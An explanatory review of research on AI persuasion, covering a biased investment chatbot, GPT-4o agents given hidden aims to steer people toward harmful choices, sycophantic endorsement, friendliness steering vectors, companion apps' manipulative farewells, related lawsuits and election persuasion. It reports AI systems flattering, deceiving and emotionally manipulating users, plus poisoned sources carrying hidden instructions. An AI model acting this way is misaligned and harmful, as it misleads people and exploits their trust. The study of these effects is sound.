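A seller's chatbot may argue for a wrong answer even when it could give the right one. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) tested this with investments that affected what participants earned. Investors first decided how many of their 100 units of experimental currency to put into an index fund in each of six periods. They then chose between two providers that tracked the same index. One charged 2 units per purchase and 9% of the final value, and the other charged 6 units and 3%.

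Which provider is better depends only on how much a person invests, because the index affects both equally. Before any change in the index, someone who invests 50 units keeps (50 − 2) × 0.91 = 43.7 with the first provider and (50 − 6) × 0.97 = 42.7 with the second, so the first is better. The second is better for anyone who invests 67 units or more.

A chatbot running on GPT-5 mini argued for a randomly chosen provider. Some investors were told that the chatbot belonged to their bank, and that a participant representing the bank would receive a bonus that depended on which provider the investor chose. Others chatted with a human volunteer who earned £2.50 for getting them to choose a particular provider. The table shows how many investors chose the better provider.

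| Adviser | Adviser promoted the better provider | Adviser promoted the worse provider |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 64% |
| Neutral chatbot | 87% | 34% |
| Bank's chatbot | 90% | 35% |
| Paid volunteer | 80% | 49% |

The neutral chatbot improved decisions when it promoted the better provider, but reduced the share of correct choices by nearly half when it promoted the worse one. Human advisers had smaller effects in both directions. The difference between the chatbot and human advisers was smaller, but still present, in a smaller test with professional financial advisers.

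Knowing that the bank had an interest made no significant difference. But investors didn't know which choice would earn the bonus, so even if they were suspicious, they didn't know which advice to discount. A mistake also cost little, about 2% of the fund's value in the example above, and some people may have decided the calculation wasn't worth the effort. A warning that named the product and the commission might work better.

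### Agents with hidden aims

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) linked trust to manipulation more directly in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*. They gave 233 people three imaginary situations each. Some had to choose a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medicine and an online clothes shop. Others had to deal with low self-esteem, a conflict with a close friend and criticism at work.

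Each situation had one good option and three harmful ones. The harmful purchases were a cheap product that might not exist, one that was over budget and had needless features, and one with a low initial price but ongoing fees. The harmful ways of coping were withdrawing, venting and self-blame. Participants rated all four options before and after talking to an agent built on GPT-4o for at least ten turns.

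The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three agents. The first was neutral and tried to help. The second had a hidden aim. Under its instructions, it earned 100 points for steering the person to one particular harmful option, 50 for either of the others and none for the good one. The third had the same aim and a list of psychological tactics. All three had the participant's scores on a personality test.

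| Outcome | Neutral agent | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases: switched to a harmful option | 28% | 61% | 60% |
| Purchases: switched to the good option | 32% | 5% | 4% |
| Personal problems: switched to a harmful option | 13% | 42% | 42% |
| Personal problems: switched to the good option | 28% | 12% | 13% |

The paper's summary gives different figures for purchases, including 36% instead of 28% for the neutral agent, but the gap between the agents is large either way. The list of tactics made little difference, which suggests that an ordinary model with a harmful aim could find effective ways to pursue it without expert help.

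Most people found the agents that were working against them helpful. For purchases, 87% of those who used the agent with only a hidden aim found it helpful, compared with 98% for the neutral agent. For personal problems, the figures were almost identical, at 86% and 87%. Without being asked, 13% of shoppers who used the agent with only a hidden aim mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 29% of those whose agent also had the list of tactics. For personal problems, fewer than 10% did in either group.

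This is good evidence that people can find an AI helpful while it misleads them, but weaker evidence that trust caused them to follow it. People who already had more trust in AI made somewhat more harmful purchases, but the relationship was not statistically significant. The decisions were hypothetical, and the products had no brand names, so participants had few existing preferences. They might have been more careful with their own money or a real friendship at stake.

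A manipulator can also interfere with the documents a chatbot consults. *The Illusion of Choice* reports an experiment that combined false sources with hidden instructions to present the evidence misleadingly. This reduced the accuracy of people's decisions by up to 50 percentage points. When AI agents decided on people's behalf, accuracy fell by up to 28 points.

### How flattery earns trust

Sabour and colleagues' manipulative agents often relied on making people feel good. The agent with the list of tactics used charm and pleasure far more than guilt. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, flattery was the strategy most closely associated with success, although this is only a correlation.

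Ordinary chatbots flatter people even without hostile instructions. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. In one example described by The Decoder, someone had left their rubbish hanging on a tree because the park had no bins. The top-voted human reply on Reddit explained that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and blamed the park.

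In a 2025 preprint, Cheng and colleagues tested AI models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models said the poster was not at fault in 51% of cases. Reddit users may be harsher than a person's friends would be, but the models also endorsed 47% of a separate set of actions involving things like deception, irresponsibility or self-harm.

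In the more realistic of the preprint's two experiments, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering AI or one that didn't flatter. On seven-point scales, those who talked to the flattering AI felt about 1 point more in the right and were about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated its answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. The experiment had no group without an AI, so it can't show how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from the other AI's criticism.

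An AI can gain trust by agreeing with people even if it doesn't sound human. In the preprint's other experiment, the researchers also varied whether the AI's response sounded humanlike or mechanical, and the effects of flattery held in both styles. Removing a chatbot's name and warm tone might therefore not reduce the trust it gains by agreeing.

Agreement can create trust because people often use it to judge an adviser when they don't know the right answer. Jones and colleagues cite earlier work by Pescetelli and Yeung, in which people without feedback put more trust in advisers who confidently agreed with them. That is often reasonable. Suppose a woman is right about 80% of yes-or-no questions. If her adviser is right 90% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree on 74% of questions:

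(0.8 × 0.9) + (0.2 × 0.1) = 0.74

An adviser who guesses will agree with a user only half the time, so agreement helps her recognise a more accurate one. But a flatterer that always takes her side seems more reliable than an adviser who is right 90% of the time, although it is right only when she is. It gains her trust without offering any evidence, and she has no reason to check what it says because she already believes it.

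Jones and colleagues removed this cue by making their AI agree with students on exactly half of the first four questions, whether it was reliable or not. This may be one reason students without feedback couldn't tell the reliable adviser from the unreliable one.

### Handing over judgement in everyday use

Experiments can't show how often people let a chatbot decide for them in ordinary life. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for cases of this in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Several of the researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. To protect privacy, the team used AI models to read and classify the conversations.

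They looked for three things: an AI encouraging false beliefs, users letting it make moral judgements for them, and users letting it make personal decisions or take over actions that depended on their values. They mostly measured the potential for harm, because a transcript rarely shows what a person values or does next. About 1 conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort a user's beliefs. Severe potential for each of the other two was rarer, but still appeared in more than 1 conversation in 10,000. At 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 would have severe potential to distort beliefs.

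About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three problems, compared with about 5% for health and less than 1% for software development. In conversations about relationships, users asked who was right in an argument, whether a partner was manipulative and what to text next. Claude often gave a confident verdict or wrote the whole message, and users rarely pushed back. When a conversation risked distorting someone's beliefs, the usual cause was flattering agreement. Claude did not often make things up.

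Sharma and colleagues also found signs of actual harm. In about 1 conversation in 2,100, a user seemed to have adopted a false belief, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of it. In about 1 in 5,600, a user seemed to have acted against their own values. Some regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted, and some of these users wrote, "It wasn't me."

These figures are probably underestimates, because people who regret following advice may never go back and tell the chatbot. However, the classification was imprecise. The AI's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but on a four-level scale, a one-level error could turn a moderate case into a severe one. The researchers also saw each conversation in isolation and studied only Claude. Handing over a decision isn't always a mistake either, since a person may reasonably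 want help with a difficult message.

In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with at least moderate potential for harm received a higher share of positive ratings than average. So did conversations in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, which suggests they hadn't noticed the beliefs were false. Ratings were below average when users had acted against their own values, probably because many of them already regretted it. Training a model on such ratings could therefore reward flattery, since much of the harm goes unnoticed or comes after the rating.

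People may keep relying on a chatbot even after they notice serious mistakes. For *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026), Beacock, Xu and colleagues interviewed and observed 51 daily users in the United States, Germany and Singapore. One business owner's chatbot repeatedly promised her a presentation for investors, but ten hours before the meeting it failed to produce one. She kept using it because she felt it had improved her life in other ways. A medical student laughed off an invented figure in a chatbot's investment advice. "Trust can't be broken because I never had it in the first place," he said. Because the study included only daily users, it would have missed anyone who gave up chatbots after a bad mistake.

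## What happens when people form a relationship with an AI?

People who talk every day to an AI that behaves like a friend tend to enjoy it less over time but become more attached to it. After a month, they are no happier or less lonely than people who talked to a colder AI. Some companion apps use emotional appeals to stop users from leaving, and such appeals work even on people who started using the chatbot 15 minutes earlier. No published experiment seems to have tested directly whether attachment makes people easier to persuade.

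### How many people use AI for company

In a Gallup survey of about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, 33% had used AI as a companion, and about 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship (Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*). Even if everyone in the other 7% had used an AI companion, they would make up only about a fifth of companion users, so most companion users had a strong in-person friendship. Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, but the survey can't show whether the AI made them lonelier or lonely people were more likely to turn to AI.

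Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'* (2026) puts companion use at 27% among American adults who use the internet. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) found that 33% of a representative sample of British adults had used AI for company or emotional support in the past year, but only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. These figures depend heavily on the definition of "companionship", which can mean a simulated romance or one conversation with ChatGPT after a bad day.

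Most of the British users had turned to general-purpose chatbots rather than companionship apps. *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship* (Lindahl, 2026) reports that many people who start using such a chatbot for other tasks are using it for emotional support within a few days.

### How to adjust a model's friendliness

Surveys can't establish how AI companionship affects people, because users choose it for themselves. Kirk and colleagues therefore randomly assigned people to versions of one model, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, that ranged from formal and impersonal to friendly and relationship-seeking. The friendliest versions joked, expressed feelings, claimed to have had experiences of their own and showed a personal interest in the user.

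The researchers set each version's behaviour with a steering vector, which alters the model's internal calculations. They chose this over written instructions because users can often override those by asking the model to behave differently. In simulated conversations, requests such as "act more like a tool" changed the behaviour of instructed models by about 4 points on a 10-point scale, but changed the behaviour of steered models by less than 0.25 points.

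As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents every word or part of a word as a long list of numbers, *h*. Certain patterns in these numbers make the reply warmer or colder. A steering vector, *v*, is a list of the same length that captures one such pattern, and researchers add a multiple of it to *h*:

h′ = h + λv

The later layers then continue from h′ instead of h. The multiplier λ sets how much of v is added to h. A positive value makes the model friendlier, a negative value makes it colder, and zero leaves it unchanged. Real lists contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses three. If h is (2.0, −1.0, 0.5) and v is (0.4, 0.2, −0.6), then h′ is (2.2, −0.9, 0.2) when λ is 0.5 and (1.8, −1.1, 0.8) when λ is −0.5.

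To find v, Kirk and colleagues collected about 16,000 pairs of replies, each with a friend-like and a tool-like answer to the same message. An algorithm then adjusted v until adding it made the friend-like answers more likely and the tool-like ones less likely, and subtracting it did the opposite. The simplest method would have been to record the model's internal states for many replies of each kind, then subtract the tool-like average from the friend-like average.

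A preliminary study with 297 people confirmed that higher doses of the vector made the model seem steadily more friend-like, with little loss of coherence. They also made it more sycophantic. Its score on sycophancy tests rose from 37% at a dose of −1.5 to 89% at 1.5, a somewhat wider range of doses than the main experiments used. Some of the effects of friendliness may therefore be effects of sycophancy.

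### A month of daily conversations

In the main experiment, 1,996 British adults talked to the model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks in 2025. The researchers assigned each person a dose of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1, and varied whether the model remembered earlier conversations. Half the participants talked about emotional and personal matters, and the others debated government policy. In a second experiment, 1,506 other people had a single session with the model and answered more questions a month later.

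The researchers wanted to separate liking from wanting, a distinction that comes from research on addiction. Liking is the pleasure an experience gives, and wanting is the drive to repeat it. The two usually go together, but smokers may crave cigarettes they no longer enjoy. To measure liking, the researchers had participants rate after each conversation how likeable and engaging the AI was. The main measure of wanting was how sad participants felt each Friday that the week's conversations were over.

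The table compares the two friendlier versions with the two colder ones, averaged over the month where there were repeated ratings.

| Outcome (0–100 scale) | Friendlier versions compared with colder ones |
|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 |
| Likeable | +5.4 |
| Helpful | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Feeling connected and understood | +10.3 |
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Relying on the AI for advice or wanting to | +2.7 |
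| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Seeing the AI as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 |

In the first conversation, people rated the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones, but by the twentieth the gap was only 4 points. People found the friendly versions a little less engaging than they had at first, and the cold ones more engaging. Over the month, they also felt less connected to the AI and less understood by it, especially with the friendlier versions.

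Sadness, by contrast, rose by an average of about 2 points a week across all versions, and faster with the friendlier ones. Kirk and colleagues conclude that how much people wanted the AI no longer matched how much they liked it, as can happen in addiction.

There is some evidence that the friendlier versions made people sadder, but it is fairly thin. The extra rise with these versions was only just statistically significant, and the study measured sadness with a single question. Most of the overall rise in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access to the AI, and many people feel a little sad when something familiar ends. The friendlier versions were still more engaging than the colder ones at the end, so people hadn't come to dislike them.

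The researchers also looked at how each participant's ratings changed. For 23% of people, liking fell while sadness rose, which the researchers call a signal of "dependency formation". For every 23 people who used a friendlier version instead of a colder one, about one more showed this pattern. The increase was one in 11 when the friendlier version discussed emotional subjects and the colder one discussed politics. But the researchers classified people only by the direction of the changes, so someone whose ratings barely moved could count as showing signs of dependency.

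### The dose that produced most attachment

Attachment was highest at the moderate dose of 0.5. The friendliest version, at a dose of 1, was less appealing and produced less attachment, perhaps because people are unsettled by a machine that claims a rich emotional life. The researchers tested only five doses, so the true peak could be some way above or below 0.5.

The researchers also scored replies from 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and found that relationship-seeking had increased by about 1 point a year on a 10-point scale. The median 2025 model was equivalent to a dose of about 0.28, more than halfway from the unmodified Llama model to the dose that produced the most attachment.

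Giving the model a memory made little difference to how much people liked it. Participants noticed the memory, but even without it they thought the friendlier versions were more personalised. A friendly manner may give people much of the feeling of being known, even when the model has no information about them.

Developers commonly train models on which replies people prefer in short, isolated conversations. Kirk and colleagues point out that relationship-seeking is most appealing in such conversations, so the training could favour behaviour that users will enjoy less after a month.

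### Effects on wellbeing

A friendlier AI improved people's mood slightly more during a conversation, but this benefit shrank over the month. By the end, friendliness had no detectable effect on a combined measure of depression, anxiety and general wellbeing, or on a combined measure of loneliness and social connection. The confidence intervals rule out effects larger than about a tenth of a standard deviation in either direction.

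The subject of the conversations mattered slightly more. People who had discussed their emotional lives ended the month with marginally worse emotional health than people who had debated policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. A comparison with the single-session experiment suggests that the policy debates helped people and the emotional conversations didn't, so the emotional conversations may have been more a missed opportunity than a source of harm. However, the researchers didn't randomly assign people between the two experiments.

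These averages come from paid volunteers, most of whom hadn't sought out a companion. They provide little evidence about people in a mental health crisis or those who talk to a companion for hours every night. The model was also far smaller than the leading ones and communicated only in text.

Using the friendlier versions for a month made AI in general seem more conscious to people, by 11 points out of 100, and strengthened their belief that it really was conscious by 5 points. A single session had no detectable effect on that belief a month later. Most participants still thought AI wasn't conscious.

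### What a goodbye can show

Questionnaires about attachment may exaggerate it, so Kirk and colleagues added a test of behaviour. At the end of the study, they told participants that the servers would be shut down and let them either say goodbye to the AI or finish immediately. The pay was the same either way, so participants who said goodbye gave up their own time.

After a month of daily conversations, 44% chose to say goodbye. The odds of doing so were about twice as high as after a single session, which implies a rate of about 28% in that group:

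(0.44 ÷ 0.56) ÷ 2.02 = 0.39, and 0.39 ÷ 1.39 = 0.28

The 28% is a useful baseline because people who have used a chatbot for less than an hour are probably just being polite or curious. The extra 16 percentage points could reflect attachment. People who said goodbye after the month had also reported more sadness at the end of each week's conversations, averaging 66 points compared with 36 for the rest.

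But the month-long group was also used to a daily routine and had agreed to a much longer study. Goodbyes were fairly common even with the coldest version, and friendlier versions as a group didn't produce significantly more of them than colder ones. A goodbye therefore seems to show some social feeling towards the AI, but is a poor measure of its strength.

### Emotional appeals to stop users leaving

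Companies that earn money from subscriptions, advertising or extras have a reason to prolong conversations. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. The researchers had GPT-4o play the user on six popular apps and, after four exchanges, send a message like "I think I'll log off now". They classified 200 replies from each app.

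| App | Replies that used emotional manipulation |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average for the first five apps was 37%. Flourish, a wellbeing app run by a public benefit corporation, was the exception, which shows that a companion doesn't have to behave this way. The most common tactic was suggesting that the user was leaving too soon. Other tactics included implying that the AI would suffer, demanding an answer, and hinting at something the user would miss. In about 13% of the manipulative replies, the character acted as if it could physically stop the user from leaving.

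De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether the tactics work. They had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion running on GPT-4, and then say goodbye. Jessie replied with either a plain goodbye or one of five manipulative messages. Participants could leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

| Jessie's reply | Average extra time | Average extra messages |
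|---|---|---|
| Plain goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Hint at something the user would miss | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| Pretending to hold the user back | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Demanding an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Suggesting the user was leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Saying it needed the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

All five tactics kept people talking for longer. The largest reported increase was up to fourteenfold, partly because people hardly ever continued after a plain goodbye. The most effective tactic added less than a minute and a half to the conversation. It also called for a reply more naturally than the others, because Jessie said she had one more thing to say and then stopped.

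People stayed for reasons other than enjoyment. Curiosity explained much of the hint's effect, while the other tactics often provoked anger, and some people wrote back only to object. In a sample of people who sent at least one more message, 75% repeated that they were leaving and 43% replied politely. One participant reassured Jessie, "You have been more than enough." In a later experiment, manipulative farewells made people more likely to say they would stop using the app and criticise it to others, especially when the message was needy or coercive.

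These results are good evidence that a chatbot can exploit people's ordinary manners, but they don't show the effects of attachment, since nobody had known Jessie for more than 15 minutes. Guilt played no measurable part in the experiment, but De Freitas and colleagues note that guilt usually depends on an established relationship, so people might feel much guiltier about leaving a companion they had known for several months.

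### Lawsuits over suicide and self-harm

The most serious claims about AI relationships come from lawsuits. Character Technologies makes Character.AI, an app on which people chat with fictional characters. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company, its founders and Google, alleging that the app had caused the death of her 14-year-old son. The defendants argued that the constitutional right to free speech barred all her claims, and that the app wasn't a product under product liability law.

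In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed, without deciding whether the app had caused the death. She declined to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech at that stage. She also held that the app was a product where the claims concerned defects in its design, such as the alleged lack of age checks, rather than the ideas it expressed.

The question never reached a trial. Moen (2026) reports in *ai chatbot lawsuits*, a review of court records published by an app maker, that Garcia and three other families settled with Character.AI. Their cases ended in October 2026, and they can't bring the same claims again. The terms of Garcia's settlement are not in the court record. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* that Character.AI filed for bankruptcy the same month.

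Kentucky's attorney general has also sued Character.AI, alleging that its chatbots encouraged users to starve and harm themselves. Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, could not reproduce this behaviour, but the alleged conversations date from 2025 and the company has since added safety measures.

Other cases concern general-purpose chatbots. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicide. A Canadian mother has since sued the company over her daughter's death, according to Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide*. Florida sued OpenAI under consumer protection law in June 2026, and at least six more states followed in October. Moen reports that by late October no court had ruled on the states' claims or found any chatbot company liable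 for a death or injury.

Even if the allegations are true, these cases can't show how common such harm is, because people only sue when something has gone badly wrong. The cases can still help researchers understand how a relationship with a chatbot becomes dangerous. According to Lindahl, a team at Carnegie Mellon University is studying the court documents for early warning signs, partly because private conversations are otherwise hard to obtain. The team suggests that growing attachment could make people more susceptible to harmful suggestions, but it has not yet tested this.

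### Does attachment make people easier to persuade?

A direct test would randomly assign people to talk to either a friend-like or an impersonal AI for several weeks. Both AIs would then argue for the same thing, and researchers would compare how far people's views moved. Kirk and colleagues collected much of the necessary data. In the policy debates, participants rated their support for a position before and after the AI argued for it. Each week, they also talked with the AI about moral dilemmas and about whether to donate part of a £5 bonus to charity. But the researchers left the results on influence for a separate paper.

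The published experiments closest to this question tested warmth or brief rapport. In *Personalized to Persuade*, 407 people used an AI assistant that argued against experts' recommendations in a fictional scenario. People who trusted the assistant more were more persuaded by it and relied on it more. However, making the assistant warmer did not persuade people by increasing their trust.

In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, Sasaki (2025) had people discuss a subject with an AI persuader and a second AI that played a fellow listener. Participants changed their minds more when the second AI accepted the argument, and most when they had also had an icebreaker session. This suggests that a little rapport can help a persuader, at least when someone else in the conversation is already convinced. But an icebreaker is very different from months of confiding in an AI companion, so the finding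 may not apply to longer relationships.

Attachment may make an AI more persuasive, since people often listen to friends and may agree with them to avoid disappointing them. In the month-long experiment, people relied slightly more on the friendlier AI for advice. Emotional conversations had a larger effect, raising reliance by 9 points compared with policy debates, and this effect grew over the month. However, the experiment measured reliance by whether people wanted to discuss problems with the AI and used its information or advice, not by whether they would accept a bad argument.

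Other findings cast doubt on whether a relationship makes an AI more persuasive. People felt less understood by the AI as the month went on, and needy appeals from Jessie annoyed many of them. In the quiz experiment with paid persuaders, people followed Claude less as they got to know it, though it had often misled them. Familiarity alone doesn't seem to be enough to persuade people. Kalla and colleagues found that a chatbot people had used for eight weeks barely changed their political views when it argued covertly.

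People who are attached to an AI willingly give it the attention that campaigns struggle to get, even if the attachment doesn't make any single argument more convincing. Attachment also gives the company that runs the AI power over its users. When Replika removed its erotic roleplay feature, some users reported reactions similar to grief. By threatening to change or withdraw a companion, a company could make people pay more or accept worse terms, even if its arguments didn't convince them.

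## Does persuasion in experiments carry over to ordinary life?

Experiments probably overstate how much AI persuades people in ordinary life, mainly because participants have agreed to pay attention. Few people accept an invitation to discuss politics with a chatbot, and their conversations with the assistants they already use rarely offer a natural opening for the subject. Those who do have the discussion often change their minds, and some act on their new views. There is no clear evidence that AI persuasion has changed an election result, but a modest effect would be very hard to detect.

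In 1959 the psychologist Carl Hovland tried to explain why experiments found much larger changes of opinion than surveys of people in everyday life. Part of his answer was that experimenters have a captive audience.

### Few people accept the invitation

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, advertised on Meta's platforms to find people willing to talk to a chatbot. One advertisement offered $1 for doing so. Of the 8,253 users who saw it, 102 sent at least one message and 73 sent at least two. According to a Chinese summary, Huxiu's *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), *Science* used this test in an August 2026 feature to show how few people will have such a conversation.

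A rate of less than 1% probably exaggerates people's reluctance, because most users scroll past any advertisement without considering it. But direct messages haven't done much better. Tadepalli describes a campaign in the 2026 US midterm elections that used a chatbot to text voters. Only 1.7% replied, and between 10% and 20% of those kept talking for an hour or more, which is about two or three in every thousand voters contacted. They may have spent more time with the chatbot than participants in most experiments do, though an hour of texting can include long gaps.

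General-purpose chatbots already have people's attention, but politics is a small part of what people use them for. Kalla and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of 250,000 American conversations with Claude in late September 2026, about five weeks before the midterms. About 0.51% concerned elections or voting, and only 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* (2026) also found that users got information from Claude rather than recommendations, and that they asked for more information near elections.

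A small share of conversations can still involve a large share of people. If someone talks to a chatbot 200 times before an election and asks about the candidates once, only 0.5% of her conversations are about the election, but that one answer may matter to her vote.

### Election conversations and advertisements

In their *Nature* study, Lin and colleagues tested persuasion during real election campaigns in the United States, Canada and Poland. For the American experiment, they randomly assigned more than 2,000 people to a chatbot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. About six minutes with the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, as Bailey and Torres (2025) report in *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*. That was roughly four times the average effect of political advertisements tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections.

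Some effects were larger. Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, describes the *Nature* study and the British experiments in *Science*, and reports that chatbots often moved opposition voters by 10 points or more. But a shift on a preference scale doesn't necessarily change a vote. A Trump supporter whose preference for Harris rises from 10 to 14 out of 100 will almost certainly still vote for Trump.

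The comparison with advertisements is also indirect, because different people saw the advertisements in different years. Chen and colleagues compared chatbots with videos directly in two survey experiments with about 10,000 people. In the first, a chatbot argued for letting undocumented immigrants pay the lower college fees charged to state residents, while other participants watched a three-minute video of a teacher making the same case. In the second, participants talked to a chatbot or watched a real campaign advertisement about immigration, transgender rights or the minimum wage. The chatbots were about as persuasive as the videos, though the advertisements were slightly more persuasive on one measure in the second experiment.

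Those chatbots may have been weak persuaders by later standards. Their instructions drew on doorstep canvassing and emphasised listening and rapport, which later experiments found less effective than providing information. They also wrote a median of fewer than 300 words per conversation, while AI persuaders in the later trials against champion debaters wrote about that much in a single message.

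### The price of a persuaded voter

To compare chatbots with advertising, Chen and colleagues estimated what it costs to win one extra supporter:

cost per persuaded voter = cost of reaching one person ÷ share of those people who are persuaded

The first Meta campaign, which offered people no payment, cost $199.74 in advertisements and produced 55 conversations, or $3.63 each. Running the model added about 5 cents per conversation. The researchers assumed that 5% of people were persuaded, because in their first experiment support for the tuition policy rose by 13 percentage points immediately and was still about 5 points higher a month later. The cost per person persuaded is therefore $3.68 ÷ 0.05, or about $74.

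| Method | Cost of reaching one person | Assumed effect (percentage points) | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, through an unpaid Meta advertisement | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Chatbot, through a Meta advertisement offering $1 | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot, through the volunteer pool Prolific | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |
| YouTube advertisement that viewers can't skip | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |

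The published version of the paper gives a range of $48 to $75 for chatbots, according to Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*

Chen and colleagues estimated that chatbots were cheaper than advertising mainly because they assumed that chatbots would keep their whole experimental effect outside a survey, while advertising would keep only 1%. That was the lowest answer they got when they asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of a video's effect would survive. The median answer was 14%.

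With their other figures unchanged, the cost per vote for advertising is $1 divided by the share of its effect that survives, or $100 at 1% and about $7 at 14%. Advertising becomes cheaper than the cheapest chatbot method if just over 2% of its effect survives. Applying the median 14% to that chatbot method too would raise its cost per vote from $48 to about $341.

There is some reason to treat chatbots and video ads differently. A person who types replies is paying attention, whereas someone waiting for a YouTube video may be looking elsewhere. But Chen and colleagues' transcripts suggested that people recruited through Meta were less persuadable or less willing to engage than Prolific volunteers, so chatbots are unlikely to keep all of their effect outside experiments. The researchers also used an advertising price of $50 per thousand views, based on what campaign professionals had recently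 paid, although Google's figures were $2.70 to $8.10. They meant to set rough bounds, and their result is better read as a favourable scenario for chatbots than as a forecast.

A chatbot that persuaded 10% of people instead of 5% would halve the cost per person persuaded, but it would do less to increase the number of people willing to talk to it. Chen and colleagues estimated that showing their $1 offer to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes. That could decide a very close election, but a month of YouTube advertising could reach 42 million people and win 21,000 votes even on the most pessimistic assumption, and about 294,000 on the experts' median assumption.

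### From opinion to action

Changing someone's opinion has little political effect unless they act on it. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues had AI models ask British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, voting reform and the treatment of pigs. The two experiments involved 14,779 people, and the conversations lasted about seven minutes. To sign, participants had to enter their name and email address on a separate website and agree to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition.

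Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and by 19.7 points in the second, from about 21% to 40%. These effects are similar to or larger than those of many earlier attempts to get signatures, including face-to-face canvassing, though the studies differ too much for a close comparison.

The strategies that changed opinions most weren't the best at getting people to sign petitions. Giving people information about the issue was among the best ways to increase support for a petition, but it raised signing by 16.2 points, the least of eight strategies. Helping people plan when and how they would act raised it by 21.2 points, and letting the model combine all the strategies raised it by 23.7. Strategies changed opinions more when people felt they had learned more (a correlation of 0.85 in the second experiment),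 but that feeling didn't predict how many signatures a strategy produced (a correlation of −0.16).

The researchers found no significant correlation between a strategy's effect on opinions and its effect on signing. This is weak evidence that the two are unrelated, because with only eight strategies, the estimated correlation of 0.18 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. The strategies also differed fairly little in how many signatures they produced, which makes any relationship harder to detect.

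The AI changed opinions mainly among people who didn't already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who did. Political scientists call getting sympathisers to act "mobilisation" and distinguish it from persuading opponents.

This could make low take-up less of a problem for some campaigns. The people most willing to talk to a party's chatbot are probably the party's own supporters, so the chatbot would win over few opponents, but it might still get supporters to donate or vote. However, participants in the petition study signed minutes after a conversation they were paid to have, and signing takes less effort than going to a polling station. In the charity trial, where AI raised more than professional canvassers, people also donated from small sums they had just received.

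### Persuasion in everyday answers

A chatbot may influence people even when nobody has told it to. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) simulated 6,000 conversations with five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The opening questions came from Reddit forums on politics, marketing, mental health and simple explanations of difficult subjects, and a language model played the user. The AI had instructions to be persuasive in some conversations and minimal instructions in others.

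Even without being told to persuade, the models used at least one persuasive technique in 7,654 of 7,657 replies, compared with 63.4% of popular human replies to the same Reddit posts. Logical appeals appeared in 68.9% of the models' replies and 22.6% of the human ones, while people relied more on negative emotions and personal experience. On mental health questions, the models switched to encouragement, which appeared in more than half of their replies.

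These figures are less alarming than they sound. The audit's 40 persuasion techniques include giving evidence and encouragement, so a chatbot that explains its advice counts as persuading. A long reply also has more room for such techniques than a short Reddit comment. Because a model played the user, the audit can't show that the techniques changed anyone's mind. It does show that an AI doesn't need special instructions to use the information-heavy style that works well in experiments.

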